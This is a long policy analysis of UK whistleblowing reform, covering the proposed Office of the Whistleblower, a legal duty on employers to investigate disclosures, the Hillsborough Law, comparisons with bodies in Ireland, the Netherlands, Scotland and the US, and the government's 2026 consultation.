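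The FCA published the review's terms of reference on 2 November. EconoTimes' *FCA Expands Andriesz Whistleblower Review, Sets Spring 2027 Report* (2026) reports that the review will examine whether the regulator met its legal duties and followed its own procedures, with a progress update in January 2027 and a final report that spring. According to AiSeek's news summary, *FCA expands whistleblowing review timeline, now expects January 2027 progress update* (2026), the reviewer is Lea Paterson, a non-executive director of the FCA.

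Until Paterson reports, nobody can fairly use the case as proof that the FCA broke its rules. But the choice of reviewer supports the campaigners' argument because Paterson, though she may be fair, sits on the board of the body she is reviewing. An outside commissioner hears complaints about the FCA but can only recommend remedies. Under the 2022 bill, the Office could investigate whether a regulator had met the handling standards and order it to change its practice. A whistleblower could ask for this without first getting MPs' attention.

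Parliament could instead set deadlines for regulators. Irish law requires the bodies that receive reports to acknowledge them within seven days, assess them and give feedback, usually within three months. But deadlines do not help much if nobody enforces them. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who directs reports to the right organisation, receives complaints that a body ignored an earlier report or took no action on it. His office's *Annual Report 2025* explains that he is not an appeals body and has no role in overseeing what others do with a report. Britain would need someone with the power to enforce its deadlines. An ombudsman could do this as well as an Office could, and would probably cost less.

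### People who are not workers

The 2022 bill would protect most of the people PIDA leaves out, but Parliament could do that without creating an Office. Ministers can already add some categories by order, and a short Act could add the rest. Ireland's definition of a worker, for example, includes volunteers and board members.

The Hillsborough Law, a government bill on the honesty of public authorities, went further in the form Mitchell described in October 2025. It would have required public authorities to have codes of ethics with reasonable protection for whistleblowers, and defined a whistleblower as any person whose disclosure would qualify if a worker had made it. Mitchell welcomes the definition but notes that the bill does not cover private companies and sets no penalty for breaching a code.

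People with no job or contract to lose, such as patients and relatives, are harder cases. A hospital might retaliate against a patient's daughter by restricting her visits, and an employment tribunal would be an odd place to take that complaint. An Office could deal with it, but having an Office does not guarantee that the law covers her. The Netherlands has a similar body, the Huis voor Klokkenluiders, but Dutch law protects only people who discover wrongdoing through work. In 28% of the advice files the Huis closed in 2025, it had to turn the person away because there was no working relationship, although it generally suggested somewhere else to go.

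### Setting and enforcing standards

Setting standards does not require a new body. Acas already publishes a code of practice on disciplinary and grievance procedures, which tribunals take into account. Parliament could ask it to write one on whistleblowing. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that some financial services firms have had to appoint a senior "Whistleblowers' Champion" since 2016. Regulators in other sectors could adopt similar rules.

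Enforcement is harder, because an Acas code normally matters only once a worker has sued, and a regulator's rules apply only to its own industry. An Office could check an employer before anything went wrong.

Dutch law requires larger employers to have a reporting procedure, but the authority cannot yet enforce this. In a 2024 survey cited by Huis voor Klokkenluiders, 74% of employers had a procedure, 10% had none and 16% did not know. Staff are unlikely to use a procedure that management does not know about. Still, the legal requirement alone seems to have led most employers to put a procedure in writing. Enforcement would matter more for how good the procedures are and whether employers follow them.

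### Ministers' reasons and other objections

Lord Callanan objected for the government that the proposal would duplicate regulators' work and weaken the link between retaliation and liability, and that a review was still pending. Kramer's second bill largely met the objection about liability, and the wait for the review ended in July 2025.

Duplication remains a serious concern. The Office and a regulator might interview the same witnesses, or each might wait for the other to act. Kramer replied that the Office would work mainly through regulators, but the 2022 bill would give it a wider role. Parliament would need to narrow the bill or write rules on which body acts first.

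Referring cases to regulators takes more effort than Kramer's reply suggests. The Irish Commissioner must normally find a recipient for each report within 14 days, but in 2025 he needed longer for 72 reports. Recipients objected that 43 reports were outside their field, and he accepted 14 of the objections. In one case, someone reported concerns about an accommodation centre to the Health Information and Quality Authority. The Authority inspects such centres, but ministers had not updated the regulations to let it take whistleblowers' reports about them. It passed the report to the Commissioner, who sent it back under a different legal heading.

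The same cases suggest that one body cannot know every sector. The Commissioner first sent a report about falsely marked imports to the national standards authority, which replied that it had no power to investigate. He accepted this and sent the report to the consumer protection regulator. *Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner* acknowledges that recipients usually know their fields better than its own staff do. An Office could hire outside experts or rely on regulators for technical questions, such as whether a ventilator was safe, and concentrate on whether an employer had handled a report honestly, which it could probably judge better.

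The cost depends on how many cases the Office investigates. If it took the 490 a year mentioned earlier, and each occupied one investigator for two months, it would need about 82 investigators. At £80,000 each including overheads, they would cost £6.6 million a year, before any spending on lawyers, advisers or appeals. These are illustrative assumptions, and a complicated fraud could take far longer than two months.

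Supporters reply that ignoring whistleblowers costs more. If an Office would have prevented the £426 million of losses that Protect estimates, the savings would pay for these investigators for more than 60 years. Some of the spending would replace what employers and departments already pay for investigations. Ireland's Department of Justice, for example, has spent almost €900,000 on external reviews of protected disclosures (Hosford, 2026, *Department of Justice spent almost €900k on external reviews of protected disclosures*).

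An Office might also be slow. Dutch law sets a target of one year for an investigation, but the responsible minister acknowledged in a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that investigations regularly take longer. In Ireland, one of the reports the Commissioner accepted in 2023 was still open in 2026. British tribunals are slow too, so an Office could take two years over a case and still be faster, though an appeal to the First-tier Tribunal could take up much of the time saved.

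Keeping both the tribunal and the Office could cause further delay. The Dutch Huis voor Klokkenluiders often waits for the court's judgment before deciding whether to investigate if a whistleblower is already suing over the same retaliation. This avoids conflicting findings, but the whistleblower has to finish the court case first. A British Office working alongside PIDA would need a rule on which route takes priority.

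The Office's combination of roles is harder to defend. Under the 2022 bill it would support whistleblowers, investigate their complaints, order redress and prosecute the people responsible. Kramer's 2025 amendment (reproduced by Parallel Parliament) made protecting whistleblowers the Office's "principal duty". An employer could reasonably doubt that the Office would judge a disputed complaint impartially.

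The bill's right of appeal to a tribunal protects employers, but it brings back much of the litigation that an Office is supposed to spare whistleblowers. It would be better for the Office to investigate and bring cases, and for a tribunal to decide them. Whistleblowers would still have a public body arguing for them, and employers would have an independent judge from the start. The Office could also ask the tribunal for urgent interim orders.

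Repealing PIDA would also make much of more than 25 years of case law less useful. Courts have decided how specific a disclosure must be, when an allegation counts as information and how to treat a manager's hidden motive. The 2022 bill uses different words, so lawyers would have to argue many of these points again. Even the 2025 amendment, which kept the rest of PIDA, would have changed the definition of a qualifying disclosure by replacing "tends to show" with "relates to" and removing the reference to the worker's reasonable belief.

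If repealing PIDA displaced the old rulings, the resulting uncertainty would usually favour the side that can afford to litigate. Some whistleblowers would not miss those rulings, several of which went against claimants. This is an objection to repeal more than to an Office, because Parliament could create an Office and keep PIDA's definitions, as Kramer's 2021 bill did.

### An Office or a Commissioner

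Whistleblowing organisations broadly agree that an outside body should have enforcement powers, but disagree about how much of the present system it should replace. The bill WhistleblowersUK drafted would repeal PIDA and move whistleblowing complaints to the new Office. *UK whistleblowing law is stuck in 1998*, a September 2025 letter from Protect and its co-signatories, proposes an independent Whistleblowing Commissioner within the government's new ethics commission, a duty on employers to investigate disclosures, and a statutory code of practice.

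The two camps are closer than their separate campaigns suggest, since the chief executive and chair of WhistleblowersUK signed the letter. The group still wanted an Office, however, and Mitchell's article calling for one appeared the following month.

Under Protect's approach, employers would do most of the investigating, the Commissioner would enforce the rules, and tribunals would continue to compensate workers. This would be cheaper than an Office that handled complaints itself, and it would preserve PIDA's case law. However, whistleblowers would still have to bring their own tribunal claims, with the costs and delays involved. The letter does not specify the Commissioner's enforcement powers, so it is unclear whether the Commissioner could stop retaliation before a hearing.

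The proposal to place the Commissioner in the Ethics and Integrity Commission could also cause difficulties. The government created the commission in October 2025 from the Committee on Standards in Public Life. It advises on standards and does not investigate individual cases. Parliament would have to give the Commissioner new powers, including over private companies, which are outside the commission's usual field. The Commissioner would then be an Office of the Whistleblower in most respects, though probably a smaller one.

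### The record of comparable bodies

No existing body has everything in the 2022 bill. The table compares four that have some of it.

| Body | Who can use it | Power over the wrongdoing | Power over retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huis voor Klokkenluiders, Netherlands | People who discover wrongdoing through work, in most sectors | Investigates as a last resort | Investigates, but cannot yet impose penalties |
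| Protected Disclosures Commissioner, Ireland | Workers in all sectors, including volunteers and board members | Passes reports on, and follows up only those that suit no other body | None |
| Independent National Whistleblowing Officer, Scotland | People who provide NHS services, including students, volunteers and contractors | Reviews how an NHS body handled a concern, and makes recommendations | Can examine how the body treated the person, but cannot award compensation |
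| Office of Special Counsel, United States | Most civilian employees of the federal government | Can require an agency to investigate and report back | Investigates, and asks a separate board for orders |

The Dutch authority is the closest in scope because it offers advice, promotes good practice and investigates both wrongdoing and retaliation. It received 697 requests for advice in 2025, up from 467 the year before, and 93 requests for an investigation, up from 28.

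The authority completed one investigation that year, which found that a ministry's arrangement for seconding staff had broken equal treatment rules. When the year ended, four others were in progress and 50 requests were awaiting assessment. The authority completed three investigations in 2023 and two in 2024. It published its first in May 2019, about three years after the law that set it up took effect.

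Lack of staff is only part of the explanation. Investigators assessed 43 requests in 2025 and did not open an investigation into any of them, often because the person had no working relationship with the organisation or the matter was an individual employment dispute. A British Office would receive many such requests too. But Huis voor Klokkenluiders (2025) also warned its ministry in a March 2025 memo that it had too few people for its existing duties and would need more before taking on new ones.

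The Dutch parliament voted in 2022 to give the country's whistleblowing authority powers of supervision and punishment, but the government has still not brought them into force. In 2025 the minister decided to start with reporting procedures and the confidentiality of whistleblowers' identities, and put penalties for retaliation on hold. The same could happen in Britain, because the 2022 bill also leaves much to later regulations. An Office could therefore open with few of the powers that would distinguish it from an advice line.

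The authority's advice service has a better record. Its advisers closed 41 whistleblower cases in 2025, 36.5% of them because the problem had been at least partly resolved and another 36.5% because the advisers could do nothing more. The authority can also refer people for free legal help without a means test, and referred 38 in 2025. The ministry has evaluated this support and reported to parliament in August 2026 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). Britain could copy the legal aid scheme without creating an Office, and doing so would directly address one of the main complaints about tribunals.

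Ireland's Commissioner has a much narrower job. The Ombudsman, currently Ger Deering, holds the post, and the Commissioner's office opened in January 2023, according to the Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner's *Protected Disclosures Commissioner publishes annual report for 2025*. It shares a budget and support staff with the Ombudsman's office. The Commissioner received 411 reports in 2025, up from 262 in 2024. More than half came through ministers or regulators, and one person sent 32. Deering thinks the increase is partly due to general complaints and personal disputes.

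He passed on all or part of 383 reports and accepted 17 for his own office to follow up. By the end of the year, his office had closed three of the 17 after an initial assessment and found preliminary evidence of wrongdoing in one. The others were on hold or still under assessment. He cannot impose penalties, so when his staff find wrongdoing, he has to refer the matter to someone who can.

The referral service is useful to some regulators and almost irrelevant to others. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority received 63 of its 96 reports in 2025 from the Commissioner or another regulator, according to its *Annual Report of Protected Disclosures 2025*. By contrast, the Central Bank of Ireland's *2025 Report on Protected Disclosures* attributes only four of the bank's 384 disclosures to the Commissioner, though his own report records 20 sent to the bank. People in finance seem to know where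 to report, so a similar service in Britain would probably help most in industries without an obvious regulator.

It also lets the Commissioner see gaps that no single regulator would notice. He drew attention to the lack of regulation of home care, and the Irish government published a bill on it in December 2025. He has had less success with accommodation centres for asylum seekers, most of which are still outside the inspection system.

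Having a Commissioner has not settled arguments about retaliation in the Irish police. The Irish Times' *Garda whistleblowers are being ‘penalised and even purged’, Dáil told* (2026) reports allegations in parliament that senior officers were hostile to staff who handled disclosures, and that those staff came under pressure to close cases more quickly. Alan Kelly, an opposition politician, also accused a former justice minister of "usurping" the Commissioner's statutory direction (Loughlin, 2026, *TD accuses Helen McEntee of depriving whistleblower of legal protections*). The Commissioner cannot settle these allegations because he has no power to rule on retaliation or supervise a report after passing it on. The government is now reviewing how the system works in practice and will consult whistleblowers (Loughlin, 2026, *Whistleblowers to be asked to share their views*).

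Scotland's Independent National Whistleblowing Officer resembles the proposed Office much more closely in how it uses standards. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman has held the role since April 2021. National standards give NHS bodies five working days to deal with a simple concern and normally 20 for one that needs investigation. Anyone dissatisfied with the result can go to the Officer, who can review how the concern was handled and recommend changes.

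This arrangement gives whistleblowers an independent check on their employer without a large new organisation, and it covers people whom PIDA does not protect. But it applies to only one public service, which has a fairly uniform structure, and its recommendations are not binding. NHS boards that ignore the Officer have to answer to ministers and the Scottish Parliament. A private company could ignore a similar recommendation with few consequences, so a UK-wide version would need the power to issue binding orders.

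The US Office of Special Counsel has the most developed enforcement powers of the four, though only for federal employees. If it finds a substantial likelihood that a disclosure reveals serious wrongdoing, it can require the head of the agency concerned to investigate and report. The whistleblower can comment on the report, and the Special Counsel then assesses whether it seems reasonable and sends it to the president and Congress. This model would suit a British Office that wanted to avoid duplicating regulators, because the agency investigates and the Special Counsel reviews its work.

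In retaliation cases, the Special Counsel investigates and can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate body, to suspend a dismissal or order a remedy. This avoids making one organisation both investigator and judge, but the Special Counsel then depends on the Board being able to act. The Board had too few members to decide appeals between January 2017 and March 2022, and thousands of cases accumulated.

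The American office also shows how much a whistleblowing office depends on the independence of its head. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, with four years left in his five-year term, and an appeals court allowed the dismissal to take effect. According to Huis voor Klokkenluiders, Slovakia's government abolished the national whistleblowing authority and set up its own replacement, which the constitutional court has provisionally blocked. Before a civil servant could safely rely on the UK Office, Parliament would need to amend the 2022 bill to limit the removal of the Office's head.

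## A legal duty on employers to act on what they are told

Parliament could require employers to look into warnings without creating an Office of the Whistleblower or any other public body. Protect has proposed such a legal duty, and in July 2025 the House of Lords voted for a version of it, which the Commons rejected two months later. A duty would close the most obvious gap in PIDA at little public cost. But it would help least where the people running an organisation are responsible for the wrongdoing, and the Lords' version did not specify who would enforce it.

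### What Protect proposed

Under Protect's proposal, all employers would have to take reasonable steps to investigate whistleblowing disclosures. Those with at least 50 staff or an annual turnover of at least £10 million would also have to set up internal reporting channels and procedures for managing reports. The Whistleblowing International Network, Transparency International UK, Spotlight on Corruption and other signatories backed both duties in an open letter with Protect in 2025.

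Under this scheme, a roofing firm with six workers would have to look into a roofer's report of unsafe scaffolding, but would not need a hotline or a written policy. A supermarket chain would need a procedure in place even if no one had reported anything.

The proposal that reached the Lords would have required ministers to define "reasonable steps" in statutory guidance. Sensible guidance would set a higher standard for large employers and for serious allegations. The owner of the roofing firm might only need to get the scaffolding inspected by a competent person, record the result and tell the roofer. A bank that receives an allegation of false accounting should secure the records and appoint an investigator who does not report to the accused. Employers would also need to be able to drop weak reports after a quick check, as some already do.

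The guidance would also need to keep investigations focused on the concern raised. Elizabeth Gardiner, Protect's chief executive, says in the charity's *Lords vote to introduce a duty to investigate whistleblowing* that employers often investigate the whistleblower instead. An employer that did so might still claim to have investigated the concern.

A duty to investigate does not require an employer to fix the problem. If the owner of the roofing firm confirmed that the scaffolding was unsafe and left it up, she would have met the duty, though she would probably be breaking safety law. Her findings would, however, make it hard to tell a safety inspector that she had not known.

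Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. The Lords amendment named no enforcer and set no penalty, so ministers would have had to choose both. They could have let workers complain to an employment tribunal, but few workers would sue over a failure that mainly endangered other people. Tribunals can already raise awards by up to 25% when an employer unreasonably ignores the Acas code on grievances. They could be given the same power over a failure to investigate, but that would only affect employers whose workers sue them for something else. Regulators could enforce the duty in their own industries and Protect's proposed Whistleblowing Commissioner could cover the rest, but the reform would then need a new public body after all.

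### The vote in the Lords

The campaign began in October 2024, when three former ministers endorsed the duty in The Times, according to Protect's *The Long Road to Reform*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel then proposed it as an amendment to the Employment Rights Bill, with support from the former Conservative minister Julian Smith. Justin Madders, the employment rights minister, replied that he had "begun to consider" such a duty. By July 2025 its supporters also included the former Conservative justice secretary Robert Buckland, the former Labour minister Margaret Hodge and the Liberal Democrat Alistair Carmichael, as an MP told a Commons debate reproduced by Westminster Brief.

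On 16 July Baroness Kramer, who had set aside her amendment for an Office, asked peers to vote on amendment 96. The Labour peer Lord Wills had drafted it with Protect's support. It would have required ministers to make regulations, within six months of the Act passing, obliging employers to take reasonable steps to investigate disclosures. The regulations would also have had to widen the circumstances in which dismissing a whistleblower is unfair. Protect wanted a dismissal to be unfair if the disclosure was one of the reasons for it, but the amendment did not specify a test.

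This version was narrower than Protect's. According to the text in Parallel Parliament, it applied only to employers that met at least one of these conditions:

- 50 or more employees
- an annual turnover or balance sheet total of £10 million or more
- operations in financial services
- some other vulnerability to money laundering or terrorist financing

The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The Employment Rights Bill* (2025) suggests that the last condition might have covered every business subject to the Money Laundering Regulations 2017. Those regulations apply to many accountants and estate agents. A two-person accountancy practice might therefore have had to investigate disclosures, while a care home with 40 staff and a turnover of £2 million would not have. That seems the wrong way round if the aim is to protect people from harm, though it makes more sense as a measure against fraud.

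The amendment also did not mention reporting channels, although Stephenson Harwood thought employers would probably have needed policies and procedures to comply. Protect told its supporters that employers would have to report on what they found, but the amendment did not require this.

The duty would have applied only to disclosures that already qualify under PIDA, so an employer would have had to decide whether a worker's complaint met tests that even tribunals find difficult. A cautious employer would investigate anything that might qualify, but a hostile one could ignore a warning and later argue that it was only a grievance. Ministers could avoid much of this problem by applying the duty to any report that might reasonably be a protected disclosure.

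Peers passed the amendment by 248 votes to 150. UK Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025), the official record, lists 178 Conservatives, 40 Liberal Democrats, 14 crossbenchers and 16 others in favour. No Labour peer voted for it, and Wills did not vote. The campaign had support from "all parties and none", as Protect later wrote, but the amendment did not have that breadth of support in the vote. The Conservatives in favour included Lord Callanan, who as a minister had twice rejected Kramer's bills for an Office. The proposals differed, but an opposition party can also support a duty without having to write the regulations or pay for enforcement.

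### The government's refusal

The Commons considered the amendment, by then numbered 46, on 15 September 2025. Peter Kyle, the new business secretary, accepted that the whistleblowing framework might not be working as well as it should, but said that any reform should be part of a broader assessment, according to Westminster Brief. MPs rejected the amendment by 314 votes to 178. The vote was the closest of the 12 on Lords amendments that day, based on the figures in *Employment Rights Bill* (Vaz, 2025).

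The government does not seem to have rejected the duty because of its cost to businesses. Kyle did not mention cost when he rejected it, and the Conservative spokesman Andrew Griffith, who dismissed the whole bill as "330 pages of red tape", was "perplexed" that the government opposed this part. Protect's *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* attributes the rejection to a decision ministers had already made to overturn every Lords amendment that was not their own.

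The Commons' formal reason was that it was "inappropriate to make changes in the manner proposed". When the bill returned to the Lords on 28 October, the minister Baroness Lloyd offered Kramer a meeting about whistleblowing and peers dropped the amendment, according to Parallel Parliament.

Kyle's argument, which was about timing, had some force because six months is not long to define reasonable steps, choose an enforcer and rewrite the dismissal test. But Grant Thornton had finished its research by March 2024, which gave the government 18 months to consider the findings. Ministers could have accepted the principle and proposed a longer deadline. Their consultation on the whistleblowing framework did not open until October 2026, more than a year after Kyle made his argument.

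The Employment Rights Act 2025 made narrower changes. It added sexual harassment to PIDA's list and strengthened employers' duty to prevent such harassment from taking "reasonable steps" to taking "all reasonable steps". It also includes a clause that voids non-disclosure agreements if they would silence people who have suffered or witnessed workplace harassment or discrimination. Kyle said the government would consult on the details before bringing this clause into force. The Act does not give employers a general duty to investigate when a worker reports wrongdoing.

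### The Hillsborough Law

On 16 September, the day after the Commons vote, the government introduced another bill about institutions that conceal their failures, the *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025). Campaigners call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool football supporters were killed. The police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the supporters.

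The Hillsborough Law bill imposes a duty of candour, requiring public officials to tell the truth about public tragedies even if it damages their reputation (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). It also creates an offence of misleading the public and reforms the old offence of misconduct in public office.

The duty of candour requires managers to be open with an inquiry, but it does not require them to act on a warning. Suppose a prison officer reports that the cell alarms do not work, the managers do nothing, and a prisoner later dies. The duty should make the managers tell the inquest about the report, but it would not have made them test the alarms. They might have acted differently if they had expected to explain themselves later, but only a duty to investigate would apply from the day of the report.

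Several campaigners tried to use the Public Office (Accountability) Bill to strengthen whistleblowing law. Tessa Munt, a Liberal Democrat MP and vice-chair of WhistleblowersUK, called for an Office of the Whistleblower at second reading, until the deputy speaker reminded her of the bill's scope (Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Debate* (2025)). She also objected to clause 9, which requires public authorities to publish codes of ethics. An earlier private member's bill from the Labour MP Ian Byrne would have required those codes to recognise the need to protect whistleblowers, including people who are not workers. The wide definition of a whistleblower that Iain Mitchell KC welcomed in October 2025 seems to come from Byrne's bill rather than the government's. Munt wanted the government to adopt Byrne's provision, but acknowledged that nobody would have a duty to investigate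 even if it did.

In evidence to the bill committee, WhistleblowersUK's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2025) warned that junior staff, such as a care worker on the minimum wage, might risk prosecution if they hid the truth and their jobs if they told it. The group proposed a new offence of interfering with another person's duty of candour. The police could then investigate a manager who threatened the care worker, and she would be a witness instead of having to bring a claim herself.

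WhistleblowersUK also proposed an Office that could formally recognise someone as a whistleblower. The employer would then temporarily need the Office's consent to dismiss them, move them or cut their pay. This protection is stronger than the interim relief in Kramer's 2022 bill, because the employer would have to ask before acting. The group took the idea from Slovakia, where the government has since tried to replace the authority responsible.

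The prime minister, Keir Starmer, and WhistleblowersUK also disagreed about how much of the private sector the bill would cover. Starmer told MPs that clause 4 extends the duty to some private bodies and contractors, and gave Fujitsu's role in the Post Office scandal as an example. WhistleblowersUK replied that most of the Post Office and Fujitsu staff who knew about the problems would not count as public officials, and that lawyers would argue over whether the others had a relevant responsibility.

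Protect (2026) supported two narrower amendments at the Commons report stage in January. Amendment 3 would have required public authorities to ensure officials could safely give information to an inquiry, investigation or inquest. Amendment 6 would have required the codes of ethics to set out where staff could take a disclosure, including outside bodies, and how the law would protect them. Better information would help, since most of the whistleblowers Grant Thornton spoke to did not know their rights when they first raised concerns. But neither amendment would have obliged an authority to investigate what its staff reported.

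The Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a long dispute over the intelligence services. The duty of candour will now cover them, with a secure process for information that could affect national security. Civil Service World's *Duty of candour* (2026) reported that the bill would then go to the Lords, which Lawless expected to approve it within weeks. But peers tabled amendments for the committee stage, listed in UK Parliament's *Committee stage Amendments on Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, and the bill was still not law in early December. A vote is due on 7 December, according to ExecProsec's *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, a petition to extend the bill to MPs and peers.

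### Would employers investigate properly?

Some employers clearly ignore warnings, but nobody knows how many. In 2024, 40% of callers to Protect's advice line said their employer had ignored them. People whose employer dealt with the problem have little reason to call, so the share among all whistleblowers is probably lower. The open letter also cites research by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which found that tips uncovered 43% of the frauds it studied, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees provided more than half of those tips. This is good evidence that warnings are worth investigating, but not that employers neglect them, because somebody evidently followed up the tips in these cases.

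In a YouGov poll commissioned by Protect in May 2025, 66% of 2,121 British adults supported a law requiring employers to investigate all whistleblowing concerns, and 3% opposed it. The question did not mention costs or what would happen to employers that failed to comply.

The cost to small firms should usually be modest. The signatories of the open letter said their plan would not burden small businesses, although its first tier applies to them too. Most small firms would receive few reports, and many of those would take only hours to check. Griffith told MPs that defending an unfair dismissal claim costs £15,000 to £20,000 in legal fees alone, so investigating reports could pay for itself if it prevented even an occasional claim. Complicated allegations would be harder to handle, because a firm with ten staff may have nobody who is both competent to investigate and uninvolved. Guidance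 could let such firms refer the matter to a regulator or share an investigator with other firms.

The risk of box-ticking is greater in large organisations, which can easily afford a policy. The crossbench peer Lord Cromwell, who supported the amendment, told the Lords that organisations love to make "big, beautiful policies" about whistleblowing and that Parliament never provides the resources to enforce its laws (Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill*).

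The civil service offers some evidence of what procedures achieve on their own. Departments have whistleblowing policies and nominated officers outside the line of management, but Protect says few monitor how well these work. In the 2024 staff survey, only 51% of civil servants agreed that it was safe to challenge the way their organisation did things. The question was about challenge in general, not whistleblowing, but staff who do not feel safe to disagree are unlikely to report their managers. A duty to investigate would at least let auditors check how many reports came in, how long each took and what the employer did, not just whether a policy exists.

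No internal procedure can make an employer independent when it investigates its own leaders. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, went to BBC Newsnight about the department's handling of the withdrawal from Afghanistan. According to Protect, she had no confidence that the department would investigate and no outside body she could approach. The Foreign Office removed her security clearance and dismissed her, and a tribunal later found that it had acted unlawfully. A duty to investigate might have made the department open an inquiry, but the department would still have chosen the investigator and set the terms of reference.

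Protect accepts that civil servants need another place to take their concerns. The Civil Service Commission can consider only breaches of the civil service code and often refers cases back to the department. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has recommended an independent commissioner to investigate concerns about national security, and Protect thinks the model would suit the civil service more broadly. Private companies have the same difficulty when the suspect is the chief executive or, in a small firm, the owner. A company could use its non-executive directors or an outside law firm to investigate, but they are not very independent when the suspect is paying them.

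A duty to investigate would help most where senior managers have not heard about a problem or have been too busy to deal with it. This may well be most cases. For the duty to work where managers are hiding something, an outsider must be able to demand the records and start a separate investigation.

### The European Union's version

The EU has a similar rule. Its whistleblowing directive, adopted in 2019, requires private employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel for reporting breaches of EU law in listed fields. Firms in financial services and others exposed to money laundering can be covered whatever their size. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days, appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up diligently, and give the whistleblower feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Firms with 50 to 249 workers can share resources for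 receiving and investigating reports. Britain left the EU before the deadline for putting these rules into national law.

Amendment 96 appears to draw on the European Commission's 2018 proposal for the directive, which had almost the same four conditions. One was a threshold of €10 million in turnover or balance sheet total, which the final directive dropped. The amendment did not include the directive's deadlines or its requirement for an impartial person. Protect's first tier would go further than the directive in one respect, by binding every employer.

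The directive also deals better with dishonest managers. Whistleblowers can go straight to an outside authority, which must follow up the report and give feedback, normally within three months. PIDA does not require prescribed persons to do either. An employer duty modelled on the directive would be incomplete without a matching duty on regulators.

There is little evidence yet of what the directive has achieved, partly because many member states adopted it late. Most Dutch employers now have a reporting procedure, but this is not entirely due to the directive, because Dutch law had required larger employers to have one since 2016. Having a procedure also does not show how often employers investigated properly or put the problem right.

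## What the government is consulting on in 2026

The government's consultation runs from 12 October 2026 to 8 January 2027. It covers a milder version of the duty to investigate that ministers rejected in September 2025, several smaller changes to PIDA, and a plan to pay people who report serious economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office (SFO). The government already supports the payments and wants advice on their design, but most of the changes for ordinary workers are still only options.

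### From the Anti-Corruption Strategy to the consultation

The consultation follows from a commitment in the Home Office's *UK Anti-Corruption Strategy 2025* (2025). In a ministerial statement of 8 December 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government promised to "explore opportunities to reform the UK whistleblowing framework", possibly including financial incentives, but did not commit to changing the law. According to Linklaters, it gave itself five years to consider the incentives.

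The charity Protect complained that the Strategy lacked urgency and largely left whistleblowing to a review of fraud law by the barrister Jonathan Fisher KC, then due in 2026. The Strategy raised the idea of incentives but gave no detail on accompanying safeguards. More than two-thirds of the whistleblowers who call Protect's advice line report serious retaliation, and it thought the government should have focused more on protecting them.

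On 15 April 2026 the government announced that it would consult on the employment framework that summer, and Dearden confirmed this nine days later. Fisher reported in July. The consultation opened in October, with one 36-page paper covering both the employment framework and the subject of Fisher's report. The business department, the Attorney General's Office, the Home Office and the Serious Fraud Office issued the paper jointly.

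The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the employment half as an exploration of possible reforms, not a settled package. The government expects to respond in 2027 and has set no date for any changes. Ministers could use their existing power to protect more groups of people by order. Most of the other changes would need an Act of Parliament, because the Employment Rights Act 1996 contains the list of wrongdoing, the test for disclosures to regulators and the deadline for interim relief.

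### A duty to follow up

Whistleblowing law does not currently require employers to respond to a warning. In a July 2025 debate recorded on Parallel Parliament, a minister acknowledged that this "sadly enables some employers to ignore a disclosure".

The government is considering two remedies. One is more detailed guidance, which would have no legal force. The other, as Osborne Clarke describes it, is a legal duty to run an effective whistleblowing procedure, set it out in a written policy and follow up reports. The duty could apply to all public-sector employers and to private employers, including charities, with at least 50 employees. It would be narrower than Protect's version, which would require every employer to investigate.

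According to Osborne Clarke, employers would have to take reasonable and proportionate steps to assess a disclosure's merits and decide what to do about it. They would not have to open a formal investigation each time. Suppose a worker at a warehouse with 200 staff reports that someone chains the fire doors shut at night. A manager could check the doors, have the chains removed and tell the worker, all in one afternoon. If a finance clerk at the same company reported fake invoices, a reasonable assessment would probably require someone outside the finance team to check the records. An employer that deleted either report unread would be in breach, even if it never retaliated against the sender.

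"Follow up" is probably a more workable requirement than "investigate", because many reports turn out to be personal grievances and formally investigating each one would produce a lot of paperwork. But a flexible duty also lets a dishonest employer call a brief, careless check proportionate, so someone outside the organisation has to be able to challenge that.

The government proposes civil rather than criminal penalties for breaches of the duty, but it is not yet clear who would impose them. Osborne Clarke does not name a body or give an amount, and the Lords' version of the duty had the same gap. The Fair Work Agency could perhaps take on the job, though it is new and busy with work on pay and holidays.

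The 50-employee threshold matches the EU directive's. Small care homes would be exempt from the duty, as they would have been under the Lords amendment, but a parish council with a single clerk would need a procedure. The government is also considering a phased start and exemptions for employers already subject to equivalent rules, which might include banks.

Large companies already have a reason to listen to reports of fraud. Since September 2025 they have been criminally liable if they fail to prevent certain frauds by their staff and other associates, unless they had reasonable procedures to stop them. Home Office guidance on those procedures emphasises effective internal whistleblowing, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A company that had ignored a warning about the fraud would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable. The new duty would therefore make more difference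 at medium-sized employers, and for concerns about safety, patients or the environment, where the fraud offence does not apply.

### Who and what the law would cover

PIDA protects workers and some other groups, and the government is asking whether it should protect more. Osborne Clarke does not list the groups being considered, but the obvious candidates are volunteers, non-executive directors, job applicants outside the NHS and self-employed contractors. Many employers already accept reports from such people, so the main effect would be to give them a claim if the organisation punished them for speaking up. Volunteers would be fairly simple to add. Contractors would be harder, because a tribunal would have to decide whether a customer ended a contract in retaliation or because it found a cheaper supplier.

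The government also wants to clarify whether the existing list of wrongdoing adequately covers corruption and risks from AI. The list already covers much corruption because bribery and fraud are crimes, but it covers favouritism less clearly. A private company director who gives jobs to relatives ahead of better candidates may not be breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may not be protected. Adding corruption to the list by name would help only if Parliament defined it more widely than the criminal law does.

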